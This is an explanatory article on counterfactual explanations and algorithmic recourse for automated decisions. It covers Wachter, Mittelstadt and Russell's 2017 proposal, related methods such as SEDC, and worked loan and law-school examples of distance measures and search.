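# Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse: Wachter et al.'s proposal and the sparse-change methods SEDC, CBR and CFproto

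## Automated decisions and the question of what would have changed them

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs to a decision would have to differ for the decision to change. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets credit, an interview, parole or a treatment, and the person affected usually cannot see how the model reached its result. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000.

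### One refused application

The same example, filled out with invented figures, introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose a bank records three facts about each applicant: income, existing debts and age. Recorded facts that a model takes as input are its *features*. The bank's model turns them into a single number, the *score*, with income and debts in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income − 2.5 × debts + age

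The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 100, the *threshold*. A model that sorts inputs into classes, here "grant" and "refuse", is a *classifier*. The applicant is 30 years old, earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. The applicant's score is 60 − 20 + 30 = 70, so the bank refuses the loan.

Each possible applicant can be represented as a point in a three-dimensional space whose axes are income, debts and age. The points that score exactly 100 form a flat sheet called the *decision boundary*, with refusals on one side. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would move a refused applicant across this boundary. The same idea applies to more complicated models, where the boundary bends and folds.

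Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may combine the estimated chance of default with costs and benefits, and so lend to a fairly risky customer if the interest rate is high enough. A refusal is therefore not the same as a prediction that the applicant will default, and an explanation of the prediction may be a poor explanation of the decision.

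Few real models fit on one line. A *black box* is a model whose workings an outsider cannot follow, because the owner keeps them private or because they are too complex. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades from three features had 941 adjustable weights. One can find a counterfactual without reading those weights, by changing the inputs, running the model again and looking at the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that this makes cause and effect easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature. However, the finding holds only for the system. That the bank would have lent at an income of £45,000 does not show that people with higher incomes are better at repaying.

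### Feature weights, similar cases and counterfactuals

The more common way to explain a model's output is to give each feature a weight for its part in the result. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) identifies LIME and SHAP as the two most widely cited methods for doing this to a finished model. LIME generates many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The formula's coefficients are the feature weights. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a reference applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because a feature's effect can depend on the order of switching, its weight is its average effect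 over all orders (in practice, over a sample of them).

Suppose the bank's average customer earns £38,000, owes £6,000 and is 42 years old, and so scores 103. SHAP would then attribute 16 points of the applicant's 33-point shortfall to income, 12 to age and 5 to debts. From this she learns what lowered her score, but not what would have got her the loan. With an average income she would have scored 86, and with average debts as well she would have scored 91, but the bank would have refused her in either case. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 paper, describes a bank customer in the same position, who learns that salary and age decided the matter and wonders whether she should wait until she is older.

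Feature weights can also mislead people about what would change a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no features, all of them "yes", and a positive decision at any score of 1 or more. The first two features add 1 point each, plus another 10 each if the third is present, for a total of 22. SHAP assigns weights of 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature looks the most important. Yet switching it off leaves a score of 2, still above the threshold, and it never affects the decision, whatever the values of the other two. Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes this, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a different system, which requires both of the first two features, produces exactly the same weights. Reversing the decision takes removing both features in the original system, but only one of them in the other. Somebody who wants a different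 decision needs to know which of these applies, and the weights don't show it.

These toy examples were built to make the point, and the evidence from real data is more mixed. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) searched for counterfactuals for 200 test cases from each of three datasets, allowing only one highly ranked feature to change. On German Credit, a public dataset with 20 features per loan applicant, the search succeeded less than half the time for each of the top three features, and often less than 30% of the time. It almost always succeeded when it could use all the features *outside* the top three, partly because seventeen features allow many more possible changes than one. On data from the lender LendingClub, where the company's own loan grade dominates, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always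 enough to produce one counterfactual. A high weight therefore sometimes does identify the feature to change, but the applicant can't tell when.

This doesn't make LIME or SHAP wrong, since they were designed to explain scores. A counterfactual also leaves out information. If the bank tells the applicant only that £45,000 would have been enough, she won't learn that her age lowered her score by 12 points.

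The bank could also point to a similar past case: another customer, aged 31, earned £30,000, owed £8,500 and did not get a loan either. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe this style of explanation as transparent and acceptable to users, but report that showing only the nearest case has shortcomings and that its relevance may be unclear. The applicant learns that the bank treats similar cases alike, but not how close she came to getting the loan. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argue that she would get more from a case with the opposite decision, such as a customer aged 33 who also owed £8,000, earned £44,000 and got the loan. The most similar recorded case with the opposite decision is called the *nearest unlike neighbour*, and it serves as a counterfactual taken from the bank's records.

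### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Even this three-feature bank allows any number of counterfactuals. The table shows some changes to the application and what the formula makes of them.

| Change | Income | Debts | Age | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30,000 | £8,000 | 30 | 70 | refuse |
| Debts cleared | £30,000 | £0 | 30 | 90 | refuse |
| Higher income | £45,000 | £8,000 | 30 | 100 | grant |
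| Debts cleared, higher income | £35,000 | £0 | 30 | 100 | grant |
| Greater age | £30,000 | £8,000 | 60 | 100 | grant |
| Negative debts | £30,000 | −£4,000 | 30 | 100 | grant |

Researchers judge such candidates by several properties, and five of them recur throughout the literature.

*Validity* means that the model gives the altered input the desired decision. An income of £45,000 meets this condition, but clearing the debts does not, even though it sounds like sensible advice.

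*Proximity* is how near the altered input is to the original. An income of £60,000 would also secure the loan, but £45,000 is nearer and more useful to the applicant, who would need an extra £15,000 rather than £30,000. Nearness depends on the choice of distance measure, however. Two changes in income can be compared directly, but comparing a £15,000 change in income with a thirty-year change in age requires a common scale.

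*Sparsity* is how few features change. Raising income to £45,000 changes one feature, while clearing the debts and raising income to £35,000 changes two. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to understand. Sparsity can conflict with proximity. The one-feature route requires £15,000 of changes and the two-feature route £13,000, so the sparser counterfactual is more distant if distance is measured in total pounds.

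*Plausibility* is how closely the altered input resembles real cases. The counterfactual in the last row of the table is valid and changes a single feature by only £12,000, a smaller change, by the same measure, than either of the routes just compared. But it requires the applicant to have a debt of minus £4,000. The formula does not rule out negative debt, so a search for the nearest counterfactual will readily return this result unless someone adds a constraint.

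*Actionability* is whether the person could make the changes. Many sixty-year-olds earn £30,000 and owe £8,000, so the counterfactual that changes the applicant's age to sixty is plausible, but applicants cannot change their age. Authors draw the line between plausibility and actionability in different places. Keane and Smyth, for example, discuss under plausibility both the suggestion that an applicant change gender and the suggestion that she earn $1 million.

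### Explaining a decision and offering a way out

It is true that the bank would have lent to the applicant if she had been 60 and everything else had been the same. This counterfactual is informative as an explanation, and she may well want to challenge a lender that holds her age against her, but it is useless as advice because she cannot change her age. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a medical example in which a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack but would not have warned him if he were a woman.

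*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines *recourse* as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing inputs that are open to change, such as income, rather than age or marital status. Recourse can exist whether or not anyone has explained the decision. A bank offers recourse if a higher income is enough to get a loan approved, but not if it scores applicants on age alone, however clearly it publishes its formula. Ustun and colleagues add that recourse can disappear when a lender raises its threshold, and that the required change can be unrealistic, as when a model would approve someone on $50,000 only if they earned $1 million.

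Conversely, the steps that would win the loan need not match the main reasons for the refusal. Clearing the debts and earning £5,000 more would be enough, although debts had the smallest of the three weights. Nor does an unhelpful counterfactual prove that the applicant has no way to get the loan. If the bank reports only the one about age, the route through income is still open, but she has not heard of it. Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual may rest on facts the person cannot change even when changing other facts would have worked, and they recommend offering several different ones. Ustun and colleagues think this falls short, because a method's failure to find an actionable change does not show that none exists.

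A counterfactual explanation concerns an application already made, and using it as a plan assumes that the model will be the same when the person reapplies. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. The applicant's other features also change over time. In a year, the applicant will be 31, and £44,500 will be enough.

### The order of events

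The ideas behind counterfactual explanations are older than the name, and they came from several lines of research.

- **1995:** Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, uses the nearest unlike neighbour, by then an existing concept, to measure how much confidence a classifier's decision deserves.
- **2002:** Pendharkar (2002) works on *inverse classification*, the problem of how to change a case's attributes so that it falls into a more desirable class. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010), in *The Inverse Classification Problem*, take it up again eight years later.
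- **2014:** Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, publish SEDC, which explains why a classifier put a document in a class by finding a minimal set of words whose removal changes the result.
- **2016:** Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, restrict inverse classification to features that a person can actually change, each at a cost and within a total budget. This is close to recourse before the term arrived.
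- **2017:** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions.
- **2019:** Ustun, Spangher and Liu introduce the term "recourse". In the same year Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, present the method now known as CFproto, which steers the search towards typical members of the desired class.
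- **2020:** Keane and Smyth publish their case-based method, which builds new counterfactuals on the pattern of pairs of real cases.

SEDC, published in 2014, predates the 2017 paper in which Verma and colleagues say Wachter and colleagues "first proposed" counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues cite SEDC as the machine-learning work most related to their own, but they say it is specific to documents because it only removes words and would not easily extend to continuous quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call that a misreading and trace the use of counterfactuals to explain system decisions to the 2014 paper. Provost is an author of both papers, so this view is hardly neutral, but the order of publication supports it. The new element in 2017 was the demand that everyone who receives an automated decision get such an explanation, whatever the model or outcome.

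## What a counterfactual explanation is for: the proposal of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

When Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017, researchers were arguing over whether people had a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Most of them took "explanation" to mean an account of the model's internal logic. Such an account is hard to produce for a complex model and hard for a layperson to follow, and companies don't want to disclose it. Wachter and colleagues avoid these problems by starting from what the affected person would do with an explanation. If it is meant to help her act, it only has to include what she needs for that, which may be very little of the model's logic.

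Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that an explanation should help a person understand why the model reached its decision, give her grounds to contest an unfavourable one, and tell her what she could change to get a better result from the same model in future. An applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000 knows that income mattered, can check the income figure the bank holds, and can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. They put some weight on the checking, because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and without a pointer she would have to go through them all to find a mistake.

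### The definition and its source in philosophy

Wachter et al. define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had had other, stated values, "and all other variables had remained constant", the model would have returned a different, stated score. Because the other variables stay fixed, one can easily check the claim by entering £45,000, leaving debts and age unchanged, and running the model again. The definition does not require the change to be small, though Wachter et al. add that an ideal counterfactual explanation alters the values as little as possible.

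Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell took the form of their counterfactual statements from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, but critics found justified true beliefs that do not seem to be knowledge. One repair, which Robert Nozick defended in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), adds a condition called *sensitivity*, which requires that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right fails this test, because she would have believed it was the same time if she had looked an hour later.

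Sensitivity requires that if *p* were false, S would not believe *p*. Wachter and colleagues replace the first *p* with *q*, so the condition becomes that if *q* were false, S would not believe *p*. When this holds, they count *q* as an explanation of the belief. In the loan example, S is the model, the "belief" is the refusal, and *q* is the fact that the applicant earns less than £45,000.

Nozick's condition tests whether a belief follows the facts, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's condition only identifies something the belief depends on. In their example, a person believes somebody is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, although it has nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, one can explain the bank's refusal of a loan without knowing what causes people to repay loans.

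The idea of the "closest possible world" comes from David Lewis, whose *Counterfactuals* (1973) is the classic account of counterfactual sentences. Roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the worlds that contain A and otherwise most resemble ours. Lewis uses closeness to settle what would have followed from a given supposition, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from the outcome the applicant wants and use closeness to pick the supposition. Because their definition holds every other variable constant, each counterfactual is true or false of the model regardless of how distance is measured. The measure determines which of the many true counterfactuals the applicant is given. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated such measures without reaching a consensus, and they leave the question of which to use in which setting largely to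 later research.

### Explanations for every decision

Wachter and colleagues call their explanations "unconditional". The safeguards in European data protection law apply only to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects, but they want people to get counterfactual explanations on request for any decision, including favourable ones. For example, the successful customer aged 33, who earned £44,000 and owed £8,000, would not have got the loan with an income below £43,500. She might want to know how narrowly she passed, especially if the bank has overstated her income.

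Wachter et al. expect both lay readers and companies to find a counterfactual easier than a full account of the model. A neural network can chain together more than a thousand functions and have over ten million adjustable parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items. They doubt that anyone could ever explain the logic of such a network meaningfully to a non-expert. A counterfactual needs only a few facts in everyday terms. For companies, it contains no data about other customers and reveals only a small part of how the model behaves. Wachter et al. make this conditional on a reasonable limit on how many counterfactuals a company must provide.

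### The case against local approximations

In 2017, the main alternative to counterfactual explanations was the kind of simplified model that LIME fits around a single case. Wachter and colleagues object that building one means trading off accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of inputs covered. They compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but over a longer distance the road may double back, and for a very long journey the driver may do best to ignore the compass and find the motorway.

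An appendix makes the same argument with a score that depends on a single variable and rises and falls as the variable increases. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fit straight lines to this curve around one fixed point, each over a different range, and the lines slope up, slope down or lie flat depending on the range. They then suppose that someone wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that matches the curve exactly at the fixed point predicts a score of −10 when the variable is −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5. Two other lines predict a score of 0 everywhere. A fourth predicts −10 when the variable is near 0.9, which is close to a local peak of the curve. The counterfactual sets the variable to 2.15, where the true score is low enough.

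Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell drew the curve to make their point, and they set exactly the task that a counterfactual performs. They admit that the two kinds of explanation are "generally incomparable", and that a counterfactual would not help a person who wanted to know how the score changes around her own position.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) give a fuller version of the argument in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They liken local approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, whereas a loan applicant who receives a list of feature weights does not know where the weights stop being reliable and may take them for a description of the whole model.

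They also doubt that a single weight per feature can describe a decision in which features interact. Suppose someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she is told it has three wings, she will assume it lost one. If she is told it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether her belief depends on the legs, on the wings or weakly on both, and no pair of weights captures this dependence.

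Another difficulty is choosing a baseline. LIME measures a feature's contribution by switching it off, which makes sense for a word in a document, because the word can be missing. But a loan model needs a salary for every applicant, so "off" has to mean some other salary, and there is no obvious way to choose it. With images, the choice can completely change the result. If grey stands for "off", for example, grey pixels seem to have no effect. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review, also finds that feature weights depend on debatable definitions of importance and that people often misunderstand them.

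Mittelstadt and colleagues base their positive case on Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, they settle for one or two causes out of many, and they explain in conversation, adjusting to what the listener already knows. Counterfactual explanations fit the first habit by design, and sparse ones also fit the second. A sentence in a refusal letter doesn't fit the third, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations that a person can question and argue with. They conclude that the field needs approximations as well, because someone who understands an approximation's limits can learn more from it than from an explanation of one decision.

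### One true counterfactual among many

A counterfactual can be exact without being relevant. Mittelstadt and colleagues call relevance the more pressing concern, because the method returns a single altered case that may have nothing to do with what the person wants to know. The three aims can require different facts. The counterfactual about age gave the refused applicant grounds for a complaint but no useful advice, while one about income can give useful advice but no grounds for a complaint. Suppose the bank has wrongly recorded debts of £8,000 for an applicant who owes nothing. It tells her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, so she checks the income figure and finds it correct. If she had checked the debts, she would have found the error, and with the record corrected an income of £35,000 would have been enough. A search for the smallest change may therefore point to a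 different feature from the one that was recorded wrongly.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a similar distinction in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Lenders in the United States must already give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. These reasons serve as a justification by telling applicants what counted against them, while a counterfactual offers guidance.

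Several counterfactuals can also be true of the same decision. In an example Wachter and colleagues take from early expert systems, a program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. It would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no deficit.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommend a diverse set of counterfactuals, which should reflect what the person is able to do, which variables can change, and what law and ethics require. They suggest running the search from several random starting points and keeping the different solutions. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points out that this cannot work for linear models such as the invented bank's, because the search has only one solution, whatever the starting point. He instead forbids the changes made in the previous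 counterfactual and searches again. The procedure drops any prohibition that would leave no solution, and stops when the search repeats itself.

Even this can miss the most useful answer. Suppose the first counterfactual for the refused applicant is an income of £45,000. The rule then holds her income at £30,000. Clearing her debts brings her score only to 90, so the second counterfactual has to raise her age. She never learns that clearing her debts and earning £35,000 would also have been enough.

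Offering diverse counterfactuals also makes it harder to keep the model secret. Suppose the bank tells her about three routes to a score of exactly 100: earning £45,000, clearing her debts and earning £35,000, or being 60. The first and third together show that £15,000 of income counts for as much as thirty years of age, and the first and second that £8,000 of debt counts for as much as £10,000 of income. Anyone who knows that the bank uses a weighted sum can then work out its decision on every other applicant. A model with hundreds of features would take far more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues argue that the more explanations a firm offers, and the more varied they are, the closer it comes to revealing its model. They think firms are unlikely to adopt a practice that fails to protect their intellectual property.

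By default, the lender picks the set, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms and finds that their explanations vary widely. This variety does no harm when the two sides want the same thing, as when a company's own data scientists are debugging its model, but when they don't, the provider has an incentive to choose the explanation that suits it best. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a malicious explainer could pick an explanation that discourages people from contesting a decision. Barocas and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning lender would have to find out a good deal more about an applicant's life to choose well for her, which would reduce her privacy.

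Wachter and colleagues suggest giving individuals or independent auditors direct access to the model, so they could request or compute counterfactuals themselves. That would take some of the choice away from the lender. They leave open who would pay for it.

### Counterfactuals about race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object to counterfactuals that change a social category. In their example, an algorithm denies a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. We can easily understand the claim that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000, but the claim that she would have got it if she had not been Latina requires us to imagine the same woman with a different race and everything else equal. They argue that this presupposes a theory of what race is.

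Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. If race is a set of inherited biological traits, one could in principle swap it for another, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated and socially harmful. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to swap. Constructivists hold that history and relations of power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary such a category on its own. So anyone who changes an applicant's race and keeps everything else the same is relying, perhaps without noticing, on the biological view.

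Their second objection concerns similarity. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, yet a world after a nuclear war is drastically different from ours, so it is hard to say which worlds count as close. The same counterfactual can be true or false depending on how worlds are ranked by similarity. They offer ten questions for designers to answer first, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why it is reasonable to keep nearly everything else about a person fixed.

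The second objection is weaker against the 2017 proposal than the first. The proposal's definition holds the other variables fixed, so the model's output settles whether a counterfactual is true, and similarity affects only which one people receive. The first objection would also fail if people read the counterfactual narrowly, as a claim about an entry in a data record, because anyone can change the entry and run the model, whatever race is. But people do not read explanations that way. The sample explanations in the 2017 paper tell some students what score they would have had if they "were 'white'", and a student will take this to be about herself rather than a column of data.

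The narrow reading also limits what a counterfactual can prove. A model that never receives race as an input may still disadvantage a racial group through inputs such as postcodes, but its counterfactuals will never mention race. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They recommend large-scale statistical analysis for detecting bias.

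### What companies have built

The strongest claims about the proposal's influence come from *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a University of Oxford submission to the 2021 national assessment of British university research. It lists Google, IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and the drone insurer Flock as companies that have put counterfactual explanations into their products. Universities write these submissions to demonstrate impact, so they are not neutral. Amazon adopted a separate measure of bias, according to the submission's details, although the summary names it as an adopter of the work on counterfactuals and bias tests.

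Google released the What-If Tool, a program for inspecting models, in September 2018. According to the Oxford submission, Google acknowledges that the 2017 paper directly underpins the tool. The What-If Tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the paper as further reading and define a counterfactual as the most similar existing data point that the model classifies differently. This is a nearest unlike neighbour, not an altered version of the person's own record, and it can differ from that record in many ways at once. In an example from *The What-If Tool* (2019), the neighbour is slightly younger, works longer hours and reports a capital gain of $0 instead of $3,411.

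Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, a set of tools for checking models, comes closer to the original idea. One component looks for minimal changes that reverse a prediction. The documentation gives the example of Taylor, who would have got a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The component uses DiCE, open-source software that produces diverse sets of counterfactuals. Microsoft Research's *DiCE* (2019) presents the software as a way to help people decide what to do after a refusal, though the research project has since ended. Data scientists see the counterfactuals in the dashboard, but an applicant like Taylor would hear about them only if the lender passed them on.

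## Computing the nearest counterfactual with few changes

Pencil and paper are enough to find a counterfactual for the invented bank, which uses a one-line formula with three features. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues adapt the method that developers use to train it. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs for a fixed set of data are close to the right answers. Wachter and colleagues apply the same kind of adjustment to one person's data, keeping the weights fixed, until the output is close to the answer that person wanted.

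### The loss and the search

Let x be the applicant's recorded features, x' an altered version of them, f(x') the model's score for the altered version, and y' the score the applicant needs. The search tries to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible:

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term is the squared gap between the score and the target. The second is the distance between the altered application and the real one. Leaving the application alone keeps the distance at zero but does nothing about the gap, so the search has to trade one against the other, and the number λ (lambda) sets the rate of exchange. The procedure runs as follows:

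1. Fill in x' with random values and pick a modest λ.
2. Adjust x' until the loss is as small as it will go.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and adjust x' again.
4. Repeat the whole search from other random values and keep the best result.

Wachter and colleagues adjust the features with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam calculates how the loss would change if each feature moved slightly, moves every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. They report that any optimiser capable of training the model works about equally well. The search needs a model with a usable gradient, which a decision tree lacks because its score stays flat and then jumps.

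Computer-vision researchers already had programs for computing *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier put it in a different class. Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Most of those programs spread tiny changes over many pixels so that a person can hardly see any difference. This can fool a classifier, but a list of thousands of pixel adjustments does not work as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had to choose a different distance to get a short list of changes.

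### Putting pounds and years on one scale

The distance they recommend divides the change in each feature by that feature's *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, and adds up the results:

d(x, x') = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

The MAD of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000, the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000, and the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £69,000, nearly all of it due to the £200,000 income.

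Dividing by the MAD gives less weight to a change in a feature that varies a lot between people. It also removes the units, so the answer is the same whether the bank records income in pounds or in thousands of pounds. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, which keeps the number of changes low.

### Why L1 changes only one feature in a linear model

Take another invented lender, which accepts applicants who score 0 or more on this formula, with money in thousands of pounds:

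score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × years in job − 0.02 × debt − 2.5

An applicant who earns £30,000, has been in the same job for two years and owes £10,000 scores −1. Suppose the MADs are 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 8 for debt. The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance:

| Distance | Income | Years in job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | +£3,900 | +7.8 | −£1,600 |
| Squared L2, changes divided by MAD | +£13,700 | +2.5 | −£3,500 |
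| L1 | no change | +10 | no change |
| L1, changes divided by MAD | +£20,000 | no change | no change |

Under the MAD-weighted L1 distance, moving any feature by one MAD adds 1 to the distance. A move of that size raises the score by 0.5 for income (0.05 × 10), 0.3 for years in the job and 0.16 for debt. Income therefore raises the score most per unit of distance. Each further MAD of income adds the same distance and the same score, so income remains the best feature to change until the applicant reaches the threshold at £50,000, a total distance of 2. Changing only years in the job would require a distance of 3.3, and any mixture of the two would fall in between.

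Squaring the changes removes this advantage. Moving one feature by two MADs now costs 4, while moving two features by one MAD each costs only 2, so it pays to spread the change around. The table also separates the two ingredients. L1 without the MADs still changes one feature, but it picks the job, since ten years is a smaller number than twenty thousand-pound steps. (CFproto, which a later section describes, adds the two kinds of distance together.)

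In the same example, the loss is smallest with no change in income when λ is 1 or less. It is smallest at £40,000 when λ is 2, at £48,000 when λ is 10, and at £49,800 when λ is 100. Once λ is above 1, the remaining gap in the score is 1 ÷ λ, so it shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. Someone has to decide when the gap is small enough. If a lender quoted £49,800, an applicant who reached that income would still be refused.

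### Five law students and three distances

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on data about American law students. Their small network predicts a student's first-year average from earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT) and race. The data record race as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it turn out biased against black students. A prediction of 0 means an average grade. For each of five students, two above average and three below, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have produced a prediction of 0.

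With plain squared L2, the search gave meaningless values for race, which is coded as 0 or 1. Race changed from 0 to 0.9 for student 2, from 1 to −0.3 for student 3, and from 0 to −1.0 for student 5. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative numbers but not the fractions. Wachter et al. therefore ran each search twice, once with race fixed at each value, and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The table lists GPA, LSAT and race, in that order.

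| Student | Recorded | Squared L2 | Squared L2, scaled | L1, divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

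Even with race fixed, the plain squared distance produces GPAs of −1.6 for student 2 and 8.4 for student 5, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. GPAs differ by a point or two and LSAT scores by dozens, so a five-point change in GPA is modest under a distance that ignores scale. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation brings the GPAs back into range but still changes all five, while the MAD-weighted L1 distance leaves them all unchanged.

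Wachter and colleagues turned the last column into sentences. Student 1 would have had an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.0, student 2 with 32.4 and student 5 with 34.9. The sentence for student 3 begins "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", and the one for student 4 has the same wording with an LSAT of 35.8.

### What a counterfactual shows about race

Students 3 and 4 have evidence that the network's prediction depended on their race. Every change adds to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual contains only changes needed to reach the target. If the network had ignored race, the run that left race at 1 would have reached the target with the same LSAT score and a shorter distance, and the method would have kept that result.

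The converse does not hold, as the previous section noted, and student 2, whose sentence leaves race alone, is an example. In the run that allowed fractions, moving race to 0.9 was enough to bring this student down to an average prediction with almost no change in GPA or LSAT. The prediction clearly depended on race for this student too, and fixing race at whole numbers hid it. (It is hard to see why the run with race fixed at 1 did not find something much closer for student 2 than a GPA of −1.6.)

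Russell later repeated the exercise on the same five students with a simpler model, logistic regression, and a method that looks for further counterfactuals after finding the first. This time, the counterfactuals for both above-average students included a change of race. Student 1, for example, would have fallen below average with an LSAT of 33.9, with a GPA of 2.5, or by being black. Russell explains that the original method penalised changes of race heavily because only 6% of the students in the data are recorded as black. With a slightly less biased model, it might not have revealed the bias. A counterfactual that changes race does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

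### Women at risk of diabetes

The other experiment in the 2017 paper uses a medical database on women of Pima heritage. A similar network takes eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returns a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have put each woman's risk at 0.5. They used the MAD-weighted L1 distance and kept every feature within the range found in the training data. Of the three women they report on, one would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, and another would have scored the same with a level of 169.5. For the third, both glucose and insulin had to change.

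The search can alter insulin without altering glucose because it treats the features as independent, although they are related in a living body. Wachter and colleagues admit that this is naive. They defend it for a person checking her records, because errors in different entries can reasonably be treated as unrelated and the L1 distance corresponds to a standard statistical model of such errors. They also think it would be extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of pregnancies, age and body mass and explain it to a layperson. This defence is weaker for someone deciding what to do about her health.

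### Local minima and narrow valleys

A neural network's loss, unlike a linear model's, can have many low points, called *local minima*, and a search that only goes downhill stops at whichever one it reaches. This is why the search uses random restarts, but no number of them proves that the best result is the nearest counterfactual. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) tested restarts on 500 cases from each of four datasets in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper behind DiCE. The search could find a valid counterfactual when they needed only one. When they asked for ten, restarts worked almost perfectly on LendingClub's loans, but most of the ten were duplicates or invalid on COMPAS, a dataset of bail applicants that has only one continuous feature.

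Russell sees a further problem in λ. It must be large to bring the score very close to the target, but a large λ makes the loss form a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. Downhill steps then tend to jump between the valley's walls instead of following its floor. The L1 distance also has a sharp kink wherever a feature equals its original value, and sparse solutions lie exactly on those kinks. A search that moves in small steps easily hops back and forth across a kink, leaving the feature slightly changed.

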